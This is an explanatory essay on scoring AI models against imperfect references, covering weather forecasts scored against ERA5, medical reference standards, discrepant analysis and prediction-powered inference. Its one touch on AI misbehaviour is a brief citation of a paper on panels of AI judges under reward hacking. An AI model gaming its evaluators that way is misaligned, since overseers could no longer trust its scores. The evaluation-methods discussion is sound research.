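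Scoring a forecast against ERA5 can hide an error inherited from ERA5. A forecast's bias against the stations is its bias against ERA5 plus ERA5's own bias against the stations. FourCastNet 3's winds had almost no bias against ERA5, but at the stations they were 0.85 m/s too weak on average, because ERA5's were 0.89 m/s too weak.

The squared errors contain a further clue. If a model's departures from ERA5 had nothing to do with ERA5's errors, its squared error against the stations would be the sum of two parts: its squared difference from ERA5 and ERA5's own squared error. For GraphCast this predicts an error of 2.94 m/s, which is what Chen and colleagues measured. For HRES it predicts 3.01, but the measured error was 2.89. Some of HRES's disagreement with ERA5 was therefore probably correction, although scoring against ERA5 counted all of it as error. (The calculation is rough, because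 the published figures are averages over stations.)

*MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) tested seven AI models against 458 weather stations in India. Average errors in temperature and wind were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Most of the models matched ERA5 more closely than any other reference. One exception was Microsoft's Aurora, which had trained on many datasets and came closest to ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts (HRES). A version of GraphCast fine-tuned on HRES data was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to HRES after that. Gupta and colleagues call testing against such references circular, because they come from the same sources as the training data.

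### The case for scoring against a reanalysis

Some of the extra error at the stations comes from the comparison rather than the forecasts, because an ERA5 value is meant to be the average over a whole grid box, while a station measures one spot. Suppose half of a box is a valley at 10°C and half is a ridge at 2°C. A model that correctly predicts the average, 6°C, will look 4°C too cold at a station in the valley.

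This mismatch probably explains much of ERA5's own error in Norway, where fjords and mountains make the wind vary over short distances. A regional reanalysis with a 2.5 km grid had an error of 2.41 m/s at the stations, compared with 2.71 m/s for ERA5. The mismatch can also make a model look better than it is. All three models had their smallest errors at Bardufoss, a sheltered valley station with weak winds. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models may predict weak winds there because their coarse grids treat the area as rough mountain terrain, which slows the wind. If so, their forecasts there are roughly right even though the models don't represent the sheltered valley.

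Stations are also unevenly spread, with few in much of the tropics, so a score based on stations alone mostly reflects how forecasts do where stations are dense. *Towards Fair Comparisons*, by Biegert, Allen and colleagues, uses ERA5 because it is consistent across space and time. Using ERA5 gave about 20 million pairs of forecasts and reference values, spread over the whole globe, for each variable and forecast length.

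Each model is commonly scored against the dataset it trained on or started from, so that differences between datasets aren't counted as forecast error. If two analyses differ by half a degree over a mountain range, forecasts that start from them will differ there by about half a degree at the start. But this practice also leaves any bias the model inherited from its dataset out of the score. Using a single reference for all models can favor some of them. Wessel and colleagues warn that ERA5-trained models probably look too good when the physics ensemble they are compared with is also scored against ERA5.

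The stations in Wessel and colleagues' check are not completely separate from the reanalysis either, because ECMWF uses their readings to make both ERA5 and HRES-fc0. This matters most when a reanalysis is tested against those stations, since the software has already pulled it towards their readings. It matters less for a three-day forecast, because the reading used to test it did not exist when the forecast began. But if a station has read slightly warm for decades, the analysis around it may be slightly warm too, and a model trained on that analysis can learn the error. The model's forecasts would then agree with the station partly because they share its error, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

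### Rainfall and training on observations

Rainfall is one of the weakest parts of ERA5. It comes largely from the physics model, which is why *AIMIP Phase 1* expresses reservations about using it as a reference. ERA5 uses no precipitation data from India, for instance, so Indian rain gauges are a more independent check than the temperature stations.

Gupta and colleagues used these gauges to test daily rainfall forecasts from GraphCast, GenCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS. The forecasts matched ERA5 more closely than they matched the gauges. They predicted light rain too often and heavy rain too rarely, and their pattern of light and heavy days was close to ERA5's. This suggests that the models had learned rainfall as ERA5's physics model produces it. They also predicted slightly too much rain in total, but that may reflect errors in the gauge data, because wind and splashing make gauges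 undercount and there are too few of them.

*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) scores AI models' forecasts against station readings to catch biases the models may have inherited from the ERA5 reanalysis. But many of the stations do not have long enough records to set thresholds for extreme rain, so the paper takes its thresholds from ERA5, which therefore still affects which cases count as extreme.

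Another option is to change the training data. In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) trained a version of NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional physics model of large-scale air movements with neural networks for the rest. They took most variables from ERA5 but rainfall from IMERG, a dataset based mainly on satellites.

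ERA5's humidity is consistent with ERA5's rainfall, which often differs substantially from IMERG's satellite rainfall, so the model could not match both ERA5's humidity and IMERG's rainfall. The researchers divided the scaling factor for ERA5's humidity in training by 100, which let the model depart from ERA5 where this helped it match IMERG. They justified this partly by pointing out that ERA5's humidity also differs from observations.

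In 20-year simulations, the resulting model was closer to IMERG than ERA5 was on heavy rain and on the time of day when rain peaks. Over land, ERA5's rain tends to peak too early in the day. The model's average rainfall was about as close to IMERG as ERA5's was, even though ERA5 takes in new observations every 12 hours and the simulation received only sea temperatures and sea ice.

But the model was also trained on IMERG, so scoring it against IMERG is circular in the same way. Most of the comparison with ERA5 covers 2002–2014, which is within the training period. Yuval and colleagues therefore also scored the model against GPCP, a rainfall dataset they had not used in training. Against GPCP, the model still forecast daily rainfall for 2020 better than ECMWF's ensemble, and it reproduced average rainfall better than conventional climate models. GPCP is only partly independent of IMERG, because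 both combine satellite data with monthly rain gauge measurements.

The claim that the model beats ERA5 on heavy rain depends mainly on IMERG being closer to the truth than ERA5. Earlier comparisons with rain gauges generally support this for extremes and monthly totals, but are mixed for periods of a day or less. IMERG also tends to overestimate heavy rain, so this result calls for some caution.

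Some researchers want to leave the reanalysis out. GraphDOP, the system studied in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), learns directly from satellite and ground measurements. It predicts what an instrument would record at a given place and time, so researchers can score it against actual readings.

*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the biases that models inherit from physics-based simulations, but also lists serious difficulties. Observations are patchy, their accuracy varies, and a system that depends on them alone is vulnerable when an instrument fails or its calibration changes. Christensen and colleagues add that a model that forecasts only at station locations would leave many people without a forecast.

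## What makes evidence independent of the simulator?

Doctors sometimes have to decide whether a new test is better than their reference test. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) points out that if a DNA test finds an infection that the older method of growing the germ in a dish did not, the older method may have missed a real infection.

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, proposed three principles for such decisions, none of which requires a perfect reference:

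1. Examine the cases where the two tests disagree.
2. Settle those cases with a "fair umpire", a further source of evidence that can tell sick people from healthy ones and does not favour either test. It can make mistakes.
3. Count consequences as umpires, such as a patient's prognosis or response to treatment. Exposure to the cause of the disease and the results of other tests can also serve.

When two tests agree on a patient, they are either both right or both wrong, so rechecking only the disagreements is enough to show which test is more accurate. The FDA advises against this because its concern is how accurate a test is, which also depends on the mistakes the two tests share.

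### What an imperfect umpire can settle

Suppose a model and a simulator answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 100. The model is right on 80 of the 100 and the simulator on 20, but the testers don't know this. An umpire gives the correct answer 70% of the time, whichever of the two is right. It will match the model on 56 of the 80 questions and, by mistake, on 6 of the 20, for a total of 62. If the model and the simulator were equally good, the umpire would match each of them about 50 times, so the testers will correctly conclude that the model is better.

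Now suppose the umpire is another version of the simulator. It is right on all 900 questions where the model and the simulator agree, and on all 20 where only the simulator is right. But it repeats the simulator's mistake on 60 of the 80 where only the model is right. This umpire is 94% accurate, yet it matches the model on only 20 of the 100 disagreements, so the testers will wrongly conclude that the simulator is much better. The less accurate umpire leads them to the right conclusion because its mistakes do not favour either side.

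For numerical answers, the algebra of shared errors gives an exact condition for fairness. If the model answers f, the simulator s and the umpire u, and the truth is t, then scoring both against the umpire gives:

difference in scores = difference in true errors − 2 × mean of (f − s)(u − t)

The umpire is fair when the last term is zero, meaning that its errors do not line up with the differences between the model and the simulator. Random measurement error usually averages out of this term. A thermometer that always reads one degree high favours the model or the simulator, whichever gives higher temperatures on average, but favours neither if their averages are the same.

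### Two umpires for tuberculosis tests

People can carry tuberculosis (TB) bacteria for years without symptoms, and no test shows directly whether they are infected. For decades doctors relied on a skin test, which can also be positive in people who have had the BCG vaccine against TB. Newer blood tests look for an immune response to proteins that the vaccine does not contain. If researchers scored a blood test against the skin test, and a vaccinated child tested positive only on the skin test, they would count this as an infection that the blood test had missed.

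Exposure can be used to judge between a blood test and a skin test for a disease, because people who spend more time near an infectious patient are more likely to catch it. In one group of contacts, each step up in exposure multiplied the odds of a positive blood test by 9.0 and the odds of a positive skin test by 1.9. Vaccination had no clear effect on the blood test, but vaccinated people had about 12 times the odds of a positive skin test, though this estimate is very imprecise (range 1.3 to 116).

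In 2003, Ewer, Deeks and colleagues published a comparison of the TB skin test and a new blood test in a school outbreak. According to i-Base's *New TB blood test shows promise*, a positive result on the blood test alone was more likely to be a true infection, while one on the skin test alone was not a strong sign that a child had been near the source.

Many exposed children escape infection, so exposure is a poor guide to whether any one child is infected. That alone does not make it an unfair standard for comparing tests. It would be unfair to the skin test if that test were better than the other at detecting infections from years before, because a comparison based on one recent outbreak would count those detections as mistakes.

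Later researchers used prognosis instead, following people to see who developed active TB. NHS's *Prognostic value of interferon release assays and tuberculin skin test* reports that the skin test predicted this about as well as two common blood tests, provided that doctors took vaccination into account when reading it. This does not contradict the studies of exposure, partly because the adjustment deals with the skin test's main known fault. Exposure is also evidence of who is infected, not of who will become ill, and most infected people never do.

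Judging a test by patients' prognosis can also be unfair, because doctors act on test results. If they treat everyone with a positive skin test, fewer of those people will fall ill, and correct results will look like false alarms. A randomised trial can prevent this by choosing at random which test guides each patient's treatment. *Comparing diagnostic tests* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2013) describes an efficient version in which everyone takes both tests and the researchers follow up only the people whose results differ.

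Medical researchers have no agreed procedure for establishing a new reference standard. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues (2026) screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that dealt with how to do this, seven about methods and six that established a standard for a particular condition. White and colleagues conclude that the field needs formal guidance.

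Five of those six used a composite standard, which combines several tests by a fixed rule. For trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection, researchers have counted a patient as infected if either a culture or a microscope examination was positive. This finds infections that the culture alone would miss. But it would not fairly compare the culture with a new test, because it counts every positive culture as correct.

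### The experimenters' regress

The evidence used to judge a simulator needs checking too, and the sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that such checks are circular. As Godin and Gingras (2002) summarise his argument, only good instruments can produce facts, but people can recognise a good instrument only by the facts it produces. Collins called this the experimenters' regress.

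Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars, but other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing convincing. If strong waves were reaching the Earth, the other detectors were faulty, and if none were, Weber's was faulty. To find out which detectors worked, the physicists needed to know whether the waves were there, but they had built the detectors to find that out. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not end the dispute, and that physicists ended it by reaching agreement on other grounds.

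*Meno's paradox and medicine* (Binney, 2017) describes a similar circularity in studies of how to diagnose disease. In one, researchers drew up criteria for eosinophilia–myalgia syndrome, a rare illness that causes severe muscle pain. They asked a panel of experts to provide 50 patients with the syndrome and 35 without it. The criteria matched the panel's diagnosis for 78 of the 85, which the researchers reported as 92% accuracy. They had kept the panel apart from the people who applied the criteria, but both groups judged by the same kinds of symptoms. The result shows that other doctors can use the criteria to reproduce the experts' diagnoses, but the criteria would have scored just as well if the experts were wrong about which symptoms mark the disease.

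*Scientific models, simulation, and the experimenter's regress* (Gelfert, 2011) concludes that simulations are not especially vulnerable to this problem, though they seem more exposed to it because people mostly run them when they do not know the right answer. The paper considers whether there is a "simulationist's regress", in which a simulation counts as good because its results are right and the results count as right because the simulation is good. Its reason for the conclusion is that researchers can vary a simulation's parts and see which results survive.

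Experiments still differ from simulations in an important way: the heat a real crystal gives off in a measuring device doesn't depend on the chemist's theory, so the measurement can surprise everyone, while a simulated crystal's behavior depends on the program's assumptions. The philosopher Archie Fields adds that scientists can often settle a conflict between two experiments by repeating them. Repeating a simulation mostly gives the same answer, so Fields looks instead for agreement among many well-built and diverse models.

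The strongest form of the objection applies to the whole chain of evidence about a scientific AI model. Developers trust the model because it matches the simulator, and the simulator because it matches measurements. But researchers sometimes decide which measurements to trust by comparing them with the simulator, as Reents and colleagues did when they discarded formation energies that differed too much from those in a DFT database. If researchers chose all measurements this way, none could count against the simulator.

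### Checks that do not assume the result

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists have many ways to check an instrument without assuming the disputed result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists several:

- **Calibration.** Before trusting a new spectrometer on an unknown substance, physicists can check that it shows the well-known pattern of light from hydrogen.
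- **Known artefacts.** Chemists sometimes had to put a sample in oil before measuring its spectrum. If the oil's own spectrum appeared in the result, as it should, they had more reason to trust the rest.
- **Ruling out other causes.** Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued that faulty data transmission, lightning and dust could not explain the signals.
- **The pattern of the results.** Galileo's primitive telescope might have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that moved like moons and obeyed Kepler's law of orbits.

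Calibration is the obvious check for a simulator, but it is only as good as the resemblance between the known cases and the disputed ones. When physicists fed artificial pulses into gravitational wave detectors, Weber's method of analysis was worse at finding them than his critics' method. But nobody could be sure that real gravitational waves would look like the pulses. Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that this case was unusual and that in most experiments the artificial signal is clearly adequate. Simulators are often closer to Weber's case. A version of DFT that gives good energies for compounds of two elements may fail on compounds of five, where there are few measurements to calibrate it on.

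Ian Hacking's reply uses a case from microscopy, in which biologists saw small dense bodies in cells and had to decide whether these were real or produced by the microscope. They saw the same pattern with ordinary light microscopes, fluorescence microscopes and electron microscopes, which work on different physical principles. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if such different microscopes all produced the same false pattern. If each of two microscopes had a 5% chance of producing it, and the causes were unrelated, the chance that both would is 0.25%. If a single cause affected both, such as a flaw in how the biologists prepared the cells, the chance could be as high as 5%.

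It takes a theory of light to say that two microscopes are "different", and someone defending the regress could raise this as an objection. But the theory has a great deal of support unrelated to dense bodies in cells. Hacking also pointed out that people kept trusting microscope images after Ernst Abbe's work on diffraction had greatly changed the theory of how microscopes form them.

These replies do not guarantee a correct result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that some experiments that passed such checks were later shown to be wrong. But the regress is circular only if the disputed result is the sole reason to trust the instrument. That may have been nearly true of the first gravitational-wave detectors, but it is not true of a thermometer or a chemist's balance.

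### Theory and shared errors

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that no observation is free of theory, since even reading a mercury thermometer relies on a concept of temperature. If they were right, requiring independent evidence to be free of theory would rule out every observation that could test the simulator.

Evidence can test a simulator fairly even if the two share assumptions, as long as the evidence does not depend on the simulator's errors. Chemists can measure a formation energy by letting a reaction run in an insulated container and recording the heat. They rely on thermodynamics and on earlier measurements of other substances, but not on density functional theory's (DFT's) approximation for the electrons, so an error in that approximation cannot affect the heat they record. The measurement and the simulation may both assume that energy is conserved, but the comparison is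 still fair because that assumption is correct.

Conversely, two methods can share an error without sharing much theory. Suppose a weather service has recorded the wrong altitude for a station. Its software will use that altitude to adjust the reanalysis, and researchers will use it when they compare a forecast with the station. The same temperature error will enter both the reanalysis and the check.

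Nobody can measure the errors in a piece of evidence without knowing the truth, so testers have to judge from how the evidence was produced whether its errors are likely to line up with the simulator's. It helps to start with a specific suspicion. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach argues that a further method supports a result when it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier methods left open. For the Ethiopian temperature jumps, ECMWF's other analysis could not show whether the late station readings were to blame, because it used them too. The smooth background forecasts were better evidence, because the software had not yet adjusted them to those readings.

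Some philosophers also apply Schupbach's account to agreement among climate models. *Robustness Reexamined* argues that this kind of reasoning has limits when applied to models rather than empirical methods. Caution is warranted with DFT, for example, because programs that differ in many details may all use the same approximation, and varying those details does not test it.

### Three questions for an umpire

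The medical principles and the replies to Collins suggest three questions to ask about any proposed umpire.

1. Does it discriminate? It should be likely to give a different result if the model is right than if the simulator is.
2. Does it share assumptions or data with the simulator? A shared assumption matters if it could be wrong in the disputed cases.
3. Did anyone tune the simulator to it?

The third question is necessary because most simulations have adjustable numbers that developers fit to data, as BSPS's *Tune In and Find Out* explains. Once they have fitted a simulator to a set of measurements, a good match with those measurements is weak evidence, because the fitting would have produced a fairly good match even if the simulator's physics were wrong. An easy precaution is to use measurements made after the developers finished the simulator.

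Testers should ask the last two questions about the model too. A model trained on satellite rainfall has an unfair advantage when testers score it against the same satellite data.

| Proposed umpire | Does it discriminate? | Shared assumptions or data | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New measurement of a compound's formation energy | Yes, if the model and simulator differ by more than the measurement error | Few | None |
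| Older measurement that a DFT database's makers used for corrections | Yes, with the same condition | Few | Favours the database |
| Second version of DFT | Only where the two versions err differently | Most of the theory | Possible, if developers fitted both to the same data |
| Weather station reading that went into a reanalysis | Yes, apart from local effects | The reading itself | Favours the reanalysis |

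The answers are usually matters of degree. Station readings, for example, are a fairer check on a three-day forecast than on the reanalysis itself.

### A compound that is made and works

Success in use is an appealing way to settle a disagreement between a model and a simulator because it seems to need no theory. Collins described how hard it was for scientists to build copies of a new type of laser, but he admitted that there was never any doubt about when one was working. Similarly, if a chemist makes a compound that the model predicted to be stable and the simulator predicted to be unstable, the model seems to have been right.

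The chemist's success is weaker evidence for the model if chemists often succeed with unstable compounds. Suppose they manage to make 60% of the stable compounds they attempt and 20% of the unstable ones. If the model and the simulator were equally likely to be right beforehand, a success raises the probability that the model is right to 75%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. But if skilled chemists can make half of the unstable compounds, a success raises it only to about 55%.

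Making a compound does not involve a DFT calculation, so synthesis itself is largely independent of the simulator. The steps before and after it can be less independent. Laboratories often use DFT to choose which compounds to attempt, and if they attempt only those predicted to be stable, they will never find the stable compounds that DFT wrongly predicts to be unstable. After synthesis, chemists identify the product by comparing its X-ray pattern with one calculated from the predicted structure. A known compound with a similar pattern can lead them to think they have made the new one, and this mistake always favours any prediction that the new compound is stable.

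On tuning, success does well. Nobody can have fitted a simulator to a compound that did not exist yet.

Whether the compound also works is a separate question. Binney points out that judging medical tests by whether patients do better, rather than by accuracy, as some researchers have proposed, does not remove the ambiguity. When patients do not fare as expected, the test may be poor or the theory of the disease may be wrong. Successes are ambiguous too. Suppose a model predicts that a molecule will lower blood pressure by binding to a certain protein, while a simulator predicts that it will not bind. If patients who take the molecule have lower blood pressure than patients who take a placebo, the molecule works. But it may be acting on a different protein, in which case the simulator was right about the binding. Settling that requires measuring the binding itself.

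## Which cases should be measured, and how many?

Independent measurements are usually expensive, so testers with thousands of cases can often measure only a few hundred. As when comparing two medical tests, measuring only the cases where the model and the simulator disagree is enough to show which is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is.

### A test with 10,000 cases

Suppose a model and a simulator each predict which of several crystal structures a compound will have, for 10,000 compounds. Their predictions match for 9,400 compounds and differ for 600. The testers can pay for 500 measurements, which we assume for now are always right. They randomly choose 200 compounds where the predictions differ and 300 where they match.

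| Group | Cases | Measured | Result | Model right, whole group | Simulator right, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 600 | 200 | Model right 130, simulator right 50, neither 20 | 390 | 150 |
| Agree | 9,400 | 300 | Both right 285, both wrong 15 | 8,930 | 8,930 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | | 9,320 | 9,080 |

The last two columns scale the results up to all 600 disagreements. For example, the model was right in 65% of the measured disagreements, so it is probably right in about 390 of the 600.

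The model's lead of 390 − 150 = 240 cases, or 2.4 percentage points, comes entirely from the disagreements. Agreed cases count equally for both, so the lead would be the same even if every agreed answer were wrong. The accuracies, 93.2% for the model and 90.8% for the simulator, depend heavily on the 15 shared errors among the 300 agreed cases. Testers who treated all agreed answers as right would calculate 97.9% for the model and 95.5% for the simulator.

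Measuring so many disagreements also makes the estimate of the lead more precise, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. If the testers had drawn all 500 cases at random from the 10,000, only about 30 would have been disagreements, and the margin would have been about 2 points, nearly as large as the lead. The margin for the model's accuracy is a little over 2 points either way.

The number of disagreements the testers need to measure depends on how one-sided the results are. If the model wins 65 and loses 25 of every 100, about 40 measurements will usually show that it is better. If it wins 50 and loses 40, the testers will need several hundred. Either way, they have to draw the cases at random within each group. If they measured only the disagreements that looked most like simulator errors, the model would win too often.

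Real measurements are sometimes wrong, which matters most for the agreed cases because there are so many. If 2% of the measurements were wrong, about 6 of the 15 apparent shared errors would be measurement errors, and the model's true accuracy would be about 95%. The lead would hardly change. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar result for panels of AI judges, showing that noise in the measure of quality looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Its remedy is a second measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

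### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers use the term discrepant analysis for rechecking only the disagreements and treating every agreed result as correct. In the 1990s, many researchers used it to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. Because the reference, cell culture, can miss infections, laboratories retested samples that were positive on the new test but negative in culture. If the retest was positive, they reclassified the patient as infected and recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity.

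Studies often retested only the samples on which the new test and the reference test disagreed, as Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues noted in 2001. A retest could then turn an apparent mistake by the new test into a success, but never the reverse.

Hadgu criticized discrepant analysis early on, in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996). In 1998 Green, Black and Johnson asked whether the method is more biased than scoring the new test against culture alone, which is a fairer question than whether it is biased at all. Defenders claimed that discrepant analysis usually gave less biased estimates of specificity than culture alone, but Hadgu disputed this in a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*.

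An invented example in the FDA's guidance shows how both sides could find support. Two tests give the same result for 211 of 220 patients, and both are wrong for 7 of those. Of the 9 disagreements, the new test is right in 8. Because the example supplies the true diagnoses, we can compare the methods:

| New test | True value | Scored against the older test | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
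| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| All results | 96.4% | 95.9% | 99.5% |

Discrepant analysis brings the specificity estimate closer to the truth, as its defenders claimed. But it makes the sensitivity estimate much less accurate, because six of the seven shared errors are infections that both tests missed, and discrepant analysis rechecks only the cases where the tests disagree.

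The FDA rejects the method as "just a more complicated wrong solution". Revising the reference can only turn disagreements into agreements, so the new test's score can never fall. Settling each of the nine disagreements by coin toss would raise agreement from 95.9% to about 98% on average. The FDA does accept a design like the one in the 10,000-case example, in which researchers apply a proper reference standard to the disagreements and to a random sample of the agreed cases.

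It also warns that rechecking the disagreements shows which test is right more often, but not by how much. That is true of sensitivity and specificity, which depend on how many patients are really ill. But the disagreements do give the difference in overall accuracy among these patients, which is 8 − 1 = 7 patients out of 220, or 3.2 percentage points.

For a related reason, Cheng and colleagues compared chlamydia tests by the ratio of their sensitivities. This ratio equals the number of infections one test finds divided by the number the other finds, because the total number of infections cancels out. Researchers therefore do not have to find the infections that both tests missed.

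*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis. Some newer versions of the method also retest a sample of the cases where the tests agreed, but the review found too little research to say whether this removes enough of the bias.

Recent studies of tests for respiratory viruses differ in how carefully they treat disagreements. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers wrote that this did not establish which result was correct, and they did not reclassify any results. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* describes retesting disagreements over four viruses and scoring both original tests against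 the majority of the three results. Two original tests that agree always form a majority, so this rule counts any error they share as correct.

### Prediction-powered inference

Testers can also combine a few measurements with a large number of simulator labels. The method is called prediction-powered inference. It relies on *anchors*, which are cases whose true answers someone has measured independently of the simulator. In the 10,000-case example it would work like this:

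1. The testers score the model against the simulator in all 10,000 cases. The two agree on 9,400, so the cheap score is 94.0%.
2. They draw 1,000 cases at random and measure the true answers. These are the anchors.
3. They compare the simulator's marks with the true marks on the anchors. With the same error rates as before, the simulator credits the model with 47 wrong answers and denies it credit for 39 right ones. It therefore overrates the model by 8 cases in 1,000, or 0.8 points.
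4. They subtract this from the cheap score and get 93.2%.

The corrected figure is right on average no matter how biased the simulator is, because the testers use the anchors to measure the bias. But a bad simulator makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the margin of error is about 16% wider than if the testers had ignored the simulator and counted the model's correct answers among the 1,000 anchors.

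The simulator helps so little because it does not reliably detect this model's mistakes. The model is wrong in 680 cases, and the simulator disagrees with it in only 210 of them. The simulator also disagrees with the model in 390 cases where the model is right.

Statisticians deal with this by giving the simulator's marks a weight between 0 and 1, both in the cheap score and in the correction. A weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With the best weight and a large enough sample, the method is never less precise than the anchors alone. How much it gains depends on ρ, the correlation between the simulator's marks and the true marks:

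value of each anchor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ is about 0.28 and the best weight is about 0.3, so with the 10,000 simulator labels, 1,000 anchors give as precise an estimate as about 1,087 anchors would alone, which saves the testers about 87 measurements.

Other applications gain more. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) estimated the accuracy of five image-recognition models by combining a small number of human labels with each model's confidence on unlabelled images. The estimates were about as precise as if they had used 50% more human labels. The improvement in ranking the models was larger, provided that the researchers chose well how much weight to give the confidence scores.

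A correction for one model may not suit another, because each shares different errors with the simulator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that using the same correction for two models substantially exaggerated the difference between them when one of the AI judges marked engineering exam questions. Some uncorrected comparisons were right, but only because the judge's errors about the two models happened to cancel.

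The number of anchors needed also depends on the judge's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies a different correction, which uses anchors to estimate how often the judge is correct on right answers and on wrong ones. If both rates are q, the corrected figure is reliably less biased than the raw one once there are roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² anchors, though a precise estimate takes more. The formula gives about 3 anchors when both rates are 90%, 30 at 60%, and more than 2,500 at 51%.

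### Robot tests with biased simulators

Robotics researchers face the same shortage of measurements, because somebody has to reset the table after every real trial. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with SureSim, a method based on prediction-powered inference. They repeated each real trial in simulation with a copy of the same object, used the pairs to measure the simulator's bias, and then added hundreds of simulation-only trials.

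One test of SureSim used a robot controller that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and measured how well it handled other objects. With 60 paired trials, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%. With a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

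For a correlation of 0.72, the formula above would allow a larger saving, about half the trials. SureSim probably saves less partly because it gives the simulator full weight, and partly because its margins of error have to be wider to be valid for small samples. Adding simulated trials stopped helping fairly soon because the 60 pairs limited how well the researchers knew the bias.

SureSim provided no benefit in one experiment. The second controller had started from four positions, one harder than the rest. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hard position, the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulator apparently predicted which position would be hard, but not which objects would cause trouble at the easy ones.

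SureSim's guarantee requires the real and simulated cases to come from the same population. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because the 120 real objects were mostly toy kitchen items and the extra simulated ones came from public libraries. The researchers filtered the libraries to resemble the real collection, but the guarantee does not account for any difference that remained.

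Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose a method that tolerates the simulator's bias instead of measuring it. Their algorithm keeps a running average of the robot's real results and a bank of many simulators. Before each real trial:

- The simulators, weighted by how well they have predicted so far, predict the robot's average result.
- The algorithm bets part of an imaginary fortune that the next result will fall on the same side of the running average as this prediction.
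- It bets more when the prediction is far from the running average and the simulators expect little variation.

The real result is then weighted in the running average in proportion to the bet. If the bets had no real advantage, the fortune would have at most a 5% chance of ending 20 times larger, so strong growth is evidence that the simulators have some predictive power.

Mahboob and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that moved a bucket to a target. Their "simulators" were made-up probability distributions with no physics. Most banks of these simulators gave better estimates than a plain average of the same real trials, especially later in the sequence, but a deliberately skewed bank did not help.

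The betting rule may explain this. Bets are small when the running average is close to the simulators' prediction, so the average tends to settle there. This helps if the prediction is good, but it can also pull the estimate towards the simulators' shared error, which is a serious drawback for testers who suspect that the simulator is wrong. Growth in the fortune does not give the probability that the estimate beats a plain average, and Mahboob and colleagues do not yet have a guarantee for the practical version of their algorithm.

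### A limit on what cheap labels can save

The 87 measurements saved in the 10,000-case example are a poor return, but no similar method could have saved many more. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit for any cheap judge, whether it is an AI model, a crowd of paid workers or a simulator. Let m be the accuracy of the model under test, and j the share of the model's answers that the judge marks correctly. Then:

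if 0.5 ≤ j ≤ m, then ρ² ≤ 0.5, so each anchor is worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

Even with unlimited simulator labels, 1,000 anchors can therefore be worth no more than 2,000 anchors without those labels. For yes-or-no questions, j is the judge's accuracy, so the limit applies whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model. This includes every model that has become more accurate than its simulator.

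The condition j ≤ m is more restrictive than it looks. A judge that meets it is no more accurate than someone who marks every answer right without reading it, who would be correct in a share m of cases. In the example, the simulator's marks are correct 91.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for marking everything right. Such a judge can still be informative. It comes close to the limit of two if the model is very accurate and the judge flags all of the model's errors plus an equal number of correct answers.

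The proof makes several other assumptions:

- Every mark is simply right or wrong.
- The anchors are a random sample of the cases.
- The estimate has to be right on average, whatever errors the judge makes.
- The method uses only the marks, and ignores what kind of case each one is.

Dorner and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions. If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, a similar limit of two holds for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Savings can also be larger where marking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dividing the cases into groups and sampling each group separately could in principle exceed the limit, but in their tests it rarely did for the strongest models.

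Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, an anchor combined with the judge's scores was worth less than two anchors alone, except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Earlier studies of such corrections rarely found gains above 50%.

The limit applies to measuring one model's accuracy, but not to finding out which of two sources is better. For that comparison, testers can learn much more from a few measurements by choosing cases where the sources disagree.

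### When only easy cases can be measured

All these estimates need anchors from the full range of cases, but testers often have measurements mainly of the easy ones, such as compounds of two or three elements. The FDA calls the resulting distortion "spectrum bias". For example, a study of only very healthy and severely ill patients makes a test look better than it is, because it leaves out the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

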